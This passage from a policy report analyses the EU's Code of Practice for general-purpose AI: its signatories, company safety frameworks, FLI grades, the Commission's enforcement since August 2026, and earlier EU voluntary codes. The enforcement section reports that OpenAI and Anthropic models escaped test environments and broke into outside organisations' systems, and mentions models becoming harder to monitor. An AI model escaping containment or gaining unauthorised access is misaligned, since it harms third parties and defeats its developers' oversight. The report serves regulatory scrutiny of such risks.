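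This would help explain why Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow signed, since they sell software or cloud services to many large businesses. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and xAI built much of its audience through the social network X, so both probably had less corporate business to lose. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and there is no public evidence that any customer chose a supplier because it had signed.

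### What refusal has cost Meta

There is no public evidence that Meta has been fined, lost a customer or delayed a launch because it refused to sign the Code. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) mentions that Meta intended to find its own way. Meta may have spent a lot on lawyers and on explaining its measures to the AI Office, but such spending would normally be private.

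The only known consequence of Meta's refusal is some bad publicity, as news reports have named it as the exception since July 2025. Meta risked little else in the year before enforcement began, and it has until August 2027 to bring its older models into compliance. The lack of a visible penalty is therefore weak evidence that refusing does a company little harm. It may still encourage other companies to refuse to sign, or to leave the code, if the AI Office does not treat Meta differently from the signatories now that it can impose fines.

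## Has the Code changed what companies do?

The Code has changed what some AI companies write down. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a separate document on how they comply with AI laws, and both documents cover a risk that the companies' older policies left out. There is much less evidence that the Code has changed how anyone tests or releases a model, partly because signatories send their most detailed reports only to the AI Office.

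### What companies had already promised

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety section of the Code's third draft with what companies were already promising in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code. For each measure in the draft's 16 safety commitments, they searched for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The documents included model cards and frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on severe risks from their most advanced models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

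This is a fairly low standard. A passage can be relevant to a measure even if the company promises less than the draft required, and five companies may be less than half the sample. The study also covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. But it shows that most of the draft's measures had some precedent in the industry. A signatory's policy that resembles the Code today may therefore have done so before the Code existed.

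Comparing signatories with other companies at a single moment is therefore misleading. Suppose that Alder, the invented company that signed the whole Code, already followed 30 of 40 safety measures before signing, while Cedar, which refused, followed 20. A year later, Alder follows 33 and Cedar 23. Alder is still ten measures ahead, but both companies added three, so signing made no visible difference. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Alder in that they had safety policies before they signed.

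A company without a policy could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based the template mainly on the final Code and put it in the public domain. The Code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, and METR suggests some. A model reaches METR's tier for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect the model's parameters against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities.

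In METR's template, the risk tier for chemical and biological weapons relies on what companies had already done. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken precautions because one of their models might have reached a similar level of risk, and METR presumes that any model with similar test results has reached the tier. On this risk, at least, the template makes the practice of three leading developers an example for the rest. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

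### One document for two laws

The Code's influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The document is also the framework OpenAI needs under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) named both sets of requirements when it published the document on 28 May 2026, about two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

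California's SB 53 is probably a bigger reason than the Code that developers' frameworks are public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites, according to the provisions reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Code asks for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also seems to come from California's SB 53. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. SB 53 uses almost the same figures, and the Code has no such figures. The new document covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

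Other passages clearly come from the Code. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, and it can skip the update if a model is "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's appendix. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's provider in the EU, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. If OpenAI finds that it is not following the Code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this. Without the Code, OpenAI would still have had to comply with the AI Act, but it is very unlikely to have chosen these exact procedures.

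It is less clear how much the procedures change decisions. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases, and under that framework its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group. The Irish board could have real influence or could mostly receive reports about decisions others have made.

The summary is also weaker than the Code in places. Signatories must by default have independent evaluators test a model before release, but OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which "may include" independent evaluators. OpenAI may still be keeping its promise, because the full Framework it must give the AI Office could be stricter than the public summary.

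Anthropic has split its policies in a similar way. Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, it now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which the Future of Life Institute dates to March 2026. The framework's section on serious incidents refers to California's law, the AI Act and the Code together, so, like OpenAI's document, it is hard to attribute to any one of them.

OpenAI described its work under the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began. Most of the practices it connects with the Code are old ones, such as testing models before release, publishing reports on them and inviting outside experts to look for flaws. The main new one is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had an obvious reason to tell European regulators about anything it had changed for them, so the short list of new practices suggests that it changed little.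 But it also wanted to show that it had always been responsible, which may have led it to play down recent changes.

### Harmful manipulation

The best evidence that the Code has changed the content of safety policies concerns harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a category for it, but both companies' new compliance documents do. Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta's latest framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but not manipulation. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta left manipulation out of its tests too.

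California's law probably does not explain this difference. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident, and a campaign to influence an election would rarely fit that definition. Meta must also comply with California's law, but it did not add manipulation.

Google may have had its own reasons for adding manipulation as a risk. xAI signed the safety chapter but did not make manipulation a separate category in the framework that the Future of Life Institute examined, so it does not fit the pattern. The evidence for the Code's influence therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose documents are explicitly about compliance.

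The companies have identified manipulation as a risk but have had more trouble measuring it. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation, one for models that help build the infrastructure of an influence campaign and one for models that can run and adapt a campaign on their own, but it treats both as exploratory. Google has a single exploratory level. OpenAI has published three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. That may well be true, since such campaigns depend on how people use a model over time, but signatories promised to set measurable tiers for manipulation too.

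### Grading signatories and non-signatories

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in summer 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

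| Company | Signed the Code? | Grade for safety framework | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No | C- | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | D | F (0.65) |
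| DeepSeek | No | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | F | Not graded | F (0.33) |

These grades do not measure compliance with the Code. The experts saw some of the Code's measures next to the evidence on each company, but only as background. The index also slightly favours signatories, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company signed.

Full signatories hold the top three places in the index and the last one. The top three also led the previous edition, so their position shows little about the Code. The changes since winter 2025 are better evidence. No full signatory graded in both editions improved, and Meta was the only company whose overall grade rose. This may be partly because the index added indicators on safety incidents and military use. For example, xAI fell partly because Grok reportedly produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, which has little to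 do with the measures in the safety chapter.

Mistral's last place is evidence against treating a signature as a sign of good practice. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from the company, although Mistral had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which companies agreed to publish one. Mistral may still be keeping its promises under the Code. It might have given the AI Office a Framework without publishing a summary, or it might not need a Framework because it has no model with systemic risk.

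### Meta and xAI on the same measures

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the Code's measures on governance and transparency. It repeated the comparison for its 2026 index, so readers can track any changes at Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and at xAI, which signed the chapter containing these measures.

| Subject | Meta, autumn 2025 | Meta, summer 2026 | xAI, both times |
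|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer, with a director of risk | Not defined |
| Who oversees risk management | Unclear | The board, with no stated power over releases | Nobody named |
| Audits | None mentioned | None described | None mentioned |
| How staff raise concerns | No internal channel mentioned | Confidential or anonymous reports, with protection from retaliation | Reports to government agencies about imminent threats |
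| What the company publishes | Model cards and research papers | A report on risks and safeguards with major releases | Planned updates, with possible redactions |

Meta's written policies moved closer to the Code in four of the five rows, while xAI's stayed where they were. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if signing were the main reason companies improve their policies.

The comparison may be unfair to xAI. Both times, the Future of Life Institute relied on a framework dated 20 August 2025, about three weeks after xAI announced it would sign. Any fuller version xAI gave the AI Office would be confidential, and the reviewers could also have missed a newer public document. They graded OpenAI on its 2025 Preparedness Framework, although the Frontier Governance Framework came out six days before their deadline. xAI could have helped by answering the survey, as it had for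 earlier editions, but did not.

California's SB 53 almost certainly led to some of Meta's improvement. Meta's new policy protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which is nearly the same wording as the law's whistleblower protection. The law also requires developers to describe their internal governance, which would explain why Meta now names the people in charge. Meta also reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute noticed more emphasis on catastrophic risks afterwards. These explanations don't depend on the Code, though it could have had an indirect effect if it influenced California's legislators.

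### Testing and release decisions

Better policies are useful only if they lead to better tests or more careful releases. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each a C+ for risk assessment, ahead of Meta's D+ and xAI's D-. Yet it found that no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as planning a biological attack, on the models it examined. The Code does not require these trials, so a signatory could skip them and argue that its other tests were good enough.

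The reviewers also doubted whether outside testing was independent, partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay external testers. Payment alone does not necessarily break the Code, which requires that an evaluator not depend on the company financially. A tester with many clients could accept a fee from OpenAI and still meet that requirement, unless OpenAI provided most of its income. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for finishing external tests only after broad internal use of a model. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the Code's main deadline for outside testing is the model's release.

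Even an auditor with access to all the test results would have trouble grading them. Signatories promise to use "state of the art" methods for much of this work, but neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, points out this gap and proposes defining the term through a process in which a wide range of experts take part. Until someone organises such a process, two auditors could study the same tests and disagree about whether the company had kept its promise.

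The AI Office is best placed to find out whether testing has changed. By comparing successive Model Reports from the same company, it could see whether the tests had become longer or the outside evaluators more independent. But it would lack equally detailed reports from before the Code, so it could measure progress under the Code better than it could measure the effect of signing.

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly weakened a safety commitment. It dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and now promises only to delay work under conditions that depend partly on its lead over competitors. According to a Future of Life Institute report, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that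 the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Three of these companies weakened their commitments despite having signed the whole Code. Because signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, a company can abandon a stricter policy and still keep its promises under the Code. There is also no good reason to think the Code caused these changes, since Meta weakened its commitments without signing, and pressure from competitors is a simpler explanation for all four cases.

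### Copyright and training data

Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety and security, and none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concerns copyright. OpenAI's July 2026 account also leaves out the copyright chapter, describing the Code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security", and does not mention the public summary of training content.

The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content and have a written copyright policy, so neither would be good evidence of the Code's influence. Only the details that the Code adds, such as a contact point for complaints or a refusal to crawl known piracy websites, could distinguish signatories from other providers.

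Web crawling offers the fairest test of the Code's effect. A website's server logs show whether a company's crawler requested pages that robots.txt had closed to it, provided that the crawler identifies itself accurately. A researcher with logs from enough websites could compare the months before and after August 2025. Meta and xAI both rejected the copyright chapter, so if signatories' crawlers began complying with robots.txt more often and those two companies' crawlers did not, the Code would be a likely reason.

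## How have the rules been enforced since August 2026?

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly taken only the first formal step, requesting information. It may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. During the summer, models from both companies escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents, because they happened during testing.

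### The enforcement steps

The AI Office prefers to start informally. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, its first tool is the "technical compliance dialogue", in which it assesses how a provider complies and clears up questions. The Office held such dialogues in the year before enforcement and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively. If they do not settle its concerns, it can turn to the formal powers in the Act, which run roughly in this order:

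1. The Commission requests information or documents. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline.
2. It evaluates the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can do this if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model, which can include its source code.
3. It requests measures, such as better documentation or new safeguards.
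4. It requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It imposes a fine.

The Commission does not have to take every enforcement step. For example, it can fine a provider for a misleading answer without ever testing a model. But under Article 93 it can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, though the Commission would struggle to justify the harsher step on weaker evidence.

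Article 93 also allows the Commission to open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the matter. A signatory could offer something it had already promised in the Code, and the Commission's decision would make that promise legally binding.

A separate regulation sets out the enforcement procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must grant access to a model, and how the Commission selects outside experts and opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. It also gives providers the right to see the file and to answer preliminary findings in writing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement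 powers.

The Scientific Panel, an outside body, can prompt the Office to act by sending it a qualified alert. This requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A request for information, made through a member acting as rapporteur, needs the support of only a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members.

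The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also announced three reporting tools. The first lets people who work with AI providers report violations securely, and the second is for companies that build on someone else's model. The third is open to any person or company, but only for complaints about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. None clearly suits a novelist who thinks a developer ignored a notice against data mining. If the developer signed the Copyright chapter, the novelist can at least use the complaints contact it promised.

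### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories also meet the AI Office as a group, through the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, the signatories set it up to help them apply the Code coherently, and the Office chairs it. A document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list. Only signatories can join, and most have, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The Office must call a meeting at least once a year and can call more on its own initiative or at members' request.

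At the meetings, members exchange views on how to carry out the commitments, discuss new research and comment on guidance documents. The Office tells them what it expects, and the Taskforce can also hear from outsiders. The fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before enforcement began. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office discussed how evidence about the real-world use of models could supplement the tests companies run before release. The meeting also covered how rightsholders can be notified automatically when a signatory changes its published information about crawlers.

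The public learns only the outline of these discussions. The Office publishes the list of participants, registers the meetings and issues high-level summaries that leave out commercially confidential material. The July summary mentions marginal-risk clauses, but an outsider cannot tell which company's clause worried the Office or whether any company agreed to change one.

The Taskforce cannot amend the Code, and its comments on guidance do not replace the Office's public consultations. But it gives signatories regular access to their regulator that Meta, authors and most safety researchers lack. This is reasonable, because companies should know what a regulator expects before it can fine them. However, officials who have let a practice pass in a Taskforce meeting may find it awkward to object to it later.

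### What the Commission has asked

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The table lists the main events that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
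| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Virkkunen discusses the requests in Dublin, and Euronews names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 25 November | The Commission itself names both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

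The date of the first requests comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who was well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU. The Office called the document a "Simple request for information" and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The name probably comes from EU competition law, where a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. The AI Act does not make that distinction, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

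Virkkunen confirmed the requests the same week, in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and she did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said some providers had not received one because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. A company that got no request in August may therefore have answered the same questions informally.

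She gave more detail on 9 October, in opening remarks to the Scientific Panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. In Dublin five days later, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

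She did not name any companies in Dublin either, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did that day. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews article.

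The European Commission reported on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that the panel had contributed questions to the requests since its meeting on 9 October. The Office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. A day earlier, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, had summarised a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission was seeking additional information. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

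It is not entirely clear from these accounts how many rounds of requests the Commission sent. The three topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin seem to match the August requests, and the detailed questions about the incidents seem to come from a second round in October or November. But the Commission has not published the requests or disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one in August.

In the latest development, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission could open them in December, or the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Both accounts can be true, because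 officials can prepare an investigation while they read the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

All known follow-up concerns loss of control. Euractiv also reported an "avalanche" of copyright requests in August, but nothing public shows what the Commission did with the answers.

### Is the Commission enforcing the Code or the Act?

The Commission bases every request on the Act, since the Code gives it no powers. In Dublin, Virkkunen also referred to the Act when she promised "all necessary steps to ensure that companies follow the AI Act rules". The Commission has not publicly accused either company of breaking the Code.

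The Code seems to have influenced the questions. Virkkunen included external evaluation among the topics, and outside evaluators are mentioned in the Code but not in Article 55. Her question about environments that models cannot escape also resembles a measure in the Code that treats a model as a possible insider threat and requires signatories to isolate it. The Commission could have drawn both subjects from the Act's general wording, but the Code was the obvious source. The Commission has also said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

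Mätzler goes further in describing what the Office expects, writing that providers should by now have signed the Code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". But a company could meet its duties under the Act with measures quite unlike the Code's. His wording may just be a lawyer's shorthand, but if officials think the same way, the Code has already become the standard for judging compliance by companies that refused to sign it.

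In an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission would probably use both texts. It could ask whether the company had done what it promised in its Safety and Security Framework and, if it had not, argue that the company had also failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. The company might answer that Article 55 did not apply to the test.

### Does the Act cover testing?

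Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. But the Code's safety chapter asks signatories to manage systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The Code can therefore cover a failed pre-release test that the Act excludes.

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case rely on the exemption, which Constantin reports would put testing beyond the Commission's reach. Article 2(8) covers "any" such activity, with no exception for tests that go wrong. The public would still have some legal protection, because the same paragraph requires companies to respect other applicable EU law while they test, and an organisation whose systems a model damages may be able to sue. The companies could also argue that testers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and that punishing accidents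 in testing might encourage companies to test less.

People who spoke to Bloomberg gave the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use. Recital 114 refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle, so the Code's phrase comes from the Act. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen well before release. The legislators evidently expected the Commission's oversight to begin before a model went on sale.

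None of this is conclusive, because a recital cannot override an article, and a company can notify the Commission about a model without being required to test its safety. The word "development" is harder to reconcile with the exemption, but the companies could argue that a provider need not deal with risks created during development until it releases the model. It could then check, for instance, whether training has taught the model to deceive its testers. That reading gives the word some meaning and leaves the exemption intact.

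The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model is placed on the market, so much depends on whether the models were already on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests that customers could already use it or soon would. If OpenAI had released it, the exemption would not cover further tests of the same model, though OpenAI might reply that it was testing a new version. The Commission's guidelines would help the Commission answer that, because they count a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

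The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test became such testing once the model reached other organisations' systems. This argument seems weak, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these models to leave the laboratory.

According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. OpenAI may therefore have been unsure whether the exemption applied. But the notice is not an admission that the Act applies, since a cautious company would send one if there was any chance it had to.

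Timing may be as big a problem for the Commission as the exemption. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but the Act's provision on fines began to apply only on 2 August. The duties were already in force, but EU law does not normally allow an authority to impose a penalty that did not exist at the time of the offence. To fine OpenAI for its handling of the risk, the Commission would probably have to show that the failure continued into August, for example because the company kept running similar tests without adequate containment. The answers to the question about what both companies have changed since the incidents would help establish this.

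### Can the Commission punish a breach of the Code alone?

The Commission cannot fine a provider just for breaking a promise made under the Code, because Article 101 does not list that as a ground for a fine. This matters in the dispute about testing, which concerns conduct covered by the Code but possibly not by the Act.

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Cedar, each test an unreleased model on 1 September 2026. Alder had signed the whole Code, while Cedar had refused to sign it. Both models escape and break into a supplier's network. If the exemption applies, the Commission cannot fine either company for the accident, or fine Alder for breaking its promise to manage risk throughout the model's life. It could still trust Alder less and question it more closely.

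If the exemption does not apply, both companies owed the same duty under Article 55 and face the same maximum fine. Alder might be slightly worse off in one respect, because it gave the AI Office a copy of its Framework, and investigators could compare what it did with what it said it would do. They would have to request the equivalent evidence from Cedar. But the Commission would have to take Alder's commitments into account when setting the fine.

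A false answer to the Commission would be risky for both companies in either case, because an exemption for a test might not cover a lie about it.

### How much can the AI Office do?

The Office has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 staff in the unit that would use the new powers. Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 people worked on AI safety. The two counts may well be consistent, because some of the 40 could belong to other units.

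At least eight Western companies, including Meta and xAI, probably have models with systemic risk. If 40 people divided their time equally among these companies, each company would get the equivalent of five people to read its Framework and Model Reports, follow up on its incidents and prepare any evaluation, with nobody left for Chinese developers.

The Office can get outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can hire independent experts for evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. The Scientific Panel is larger than the safety unit, but most of its members work in academia, not for the Office. On 23 November the panel was still defining its first tasks on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

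Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the letter calls for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code, and for the Commission to follow its requests for information with the other steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

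Part of the letter goes beyond what the Commission has confirmed. It refers to systems that attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had affected the EU. The Commission also cannot fully enforce the Code, at least against a company that breaks a promise without breaking the Act.

The letter's complaint about verification is stronger. The most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing use and test results. The Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents also rely on self-reporting. A company asked to list every time a model breached containment can list only the breaches it noticed, and the Office would need its own access to models or records to find the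 rest. The Act lets the Office demand access to models, but the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation of one.

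## What happened to earlier EU codes that were tied to legislation?

European carmakers missed an emissions target they had set themselves in 1998, and the EU replaced the target with a binding regulation in 2009. Online platforms dropped almost a third of their commitments under the Code of Practice on Disinformation shortly before it gained a formal role in EU law in 2025. Both codes came before the related laws, while the General-Purpose AI Code came after the AI Act.

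### The carmakers' agreement of 1998

In 1998 the EU had a standard way of measuring a car's carbon dioxide emissions but no law that limited them. A 1995 strategy relied on voluntary industry commitments, better information for buyers, and tax measures to promote efficient cars, according to a later regulation (European Union, 2009). ACEA, the European carmakers' association, then promised that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than the 1995 average of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same level by 2009. The carmakers wanted to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

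The target applied to all the members' new cars taken together. A company could sell increasingly heavy and inefficient cars without breaking the agreement, as long as its competitors made up the difference. DieselNet's list of the main provisions includes no penalty.

At first the carmakers seemed to be on course. The agreement had an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and IEMA reports that the average new car that year emitted almost 12% less than in 1995, which is roughly 164 grams. But meeting the interim target still left more than half of the promised cut for the last five years. The average had fallen by about 2.8 grams a year since 1995 and now had to fall by about 4.8.

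European carmakers missed the 2008 CO2 goal. Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* cites an unnamed Commission source who expected them to reach 145 to 148 grams per kilometre that year and thought it "politically incorrect" to admit this openly. The actual average for new cars sold in the EU in 2008 was higher still, at about 154 grams. The European Commission (2010) concluded that its earlier strategy had "only partly achieved" its objectives.

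The agreement probably caused only some of the improvement. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes carmakers' introduction of fuel-saving technology during 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new taxes based on emissions.

The agreement very probably delayed a law. Transport & Environment says its failure was clear by 2006 and inspired the binding targets. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the EU would miss its goal of 120 grams by 2012 without additional measures, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The Commission proposed the regulation later that year, and the new limit began to apply in 2012. At the same pace, a proposal in 1998 could have produced a limit by 2003, nine years earlier. Nine years is a high estimate of the delay, because the member states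 might not have agreed to any limit in 1998.

The regulation set an average of 130 grams by 2012 (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009). This was stricter than the voluntary target but weaker than the EU's goal of 120 grams, and the EU intended other measures to supply the remaining ten. The European Commission (2010) then treated the old commitments as superseded, and no carmaker paid anything for missing them. The new law still used an average for new cars, but it gave each manufacturer its own target and charged those that exceeded it.

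### The disinformation code before the law

When the first Code of Practice on Disinformation came out in September 2018, the EU had no law specifically about disinformation on online platforms. A working group of platforms and advertising associations wrote the code, while media organisations, academics and civil society groups could only advise. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign, and each signatory chose which of the 15 commitments to accept. The code was again backed by the threat of legislation. According to eucrim's *Self-Assessment Reports on EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the Commission planned to decide after an assessment whether self-regulation was satisfactory or to take further regulatory measures.

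The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) found that the main platforms had begun to label political advertisements in the EU and collect them in public archives. Facebook ran about 444,000 such advertisements between March and September 2019. But the platforms mostly reported figures for the whole EU, so national regulators could not tell what had happened in their own countries. The code also lacked indicators for comparing platforms.

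The signatories had also promised to choose an outside organisation to review their reports but never managed to engage one. The European Commission called this a breach of the code, but the only sanction was expulsion, which depended on the other signatories' willingness to "repudiate a peer". The EU's group of audiovisual regulators recommended moving from self-regulation to co-regulation, with a formal way to monitor and enforce the commitments.

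The Commission asked the signatories to write a stronger code while it was proposing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In its 2021 guidance, quoted by EU Monitor, it told the largest platforms that they would benefit from joining "in anticipation of new obligations" under the proposed law. The 2022 version of the code had 44 commitments and 128 measures, many with detailed indicators. It came out a few months before the EU adopted the DSA, so its drafters knew fairly well what the law would require. However, when Mündges and Park (2024) examined the platforms' reports in *But did they really?*, they found only partial compliance.

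### X leaves the code

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Its last report had lacked specific information, according to DW's *EU: Twitter leaves voluntary pact on fighting disinformation* (2023). Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that "obligations remain" and that fighting disinformation would be a legal duty from 25 August. Twitter was therefore subject to neither the code nor the new duties for about three months.

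X faced no penalty for leaving, but in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking the DSA, in the first non-compliance decision under that law. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the misleading blue checkmarks that X sold to users and an advertising archive that was unreliable and hard to search. Platforms had voluntarily promised in the 2018 code to make political advertisements public, and the DSA then required the largest platforms to keep an archive of all advertisements. The code may well have shaped this part of the law by giving legislators a working example.

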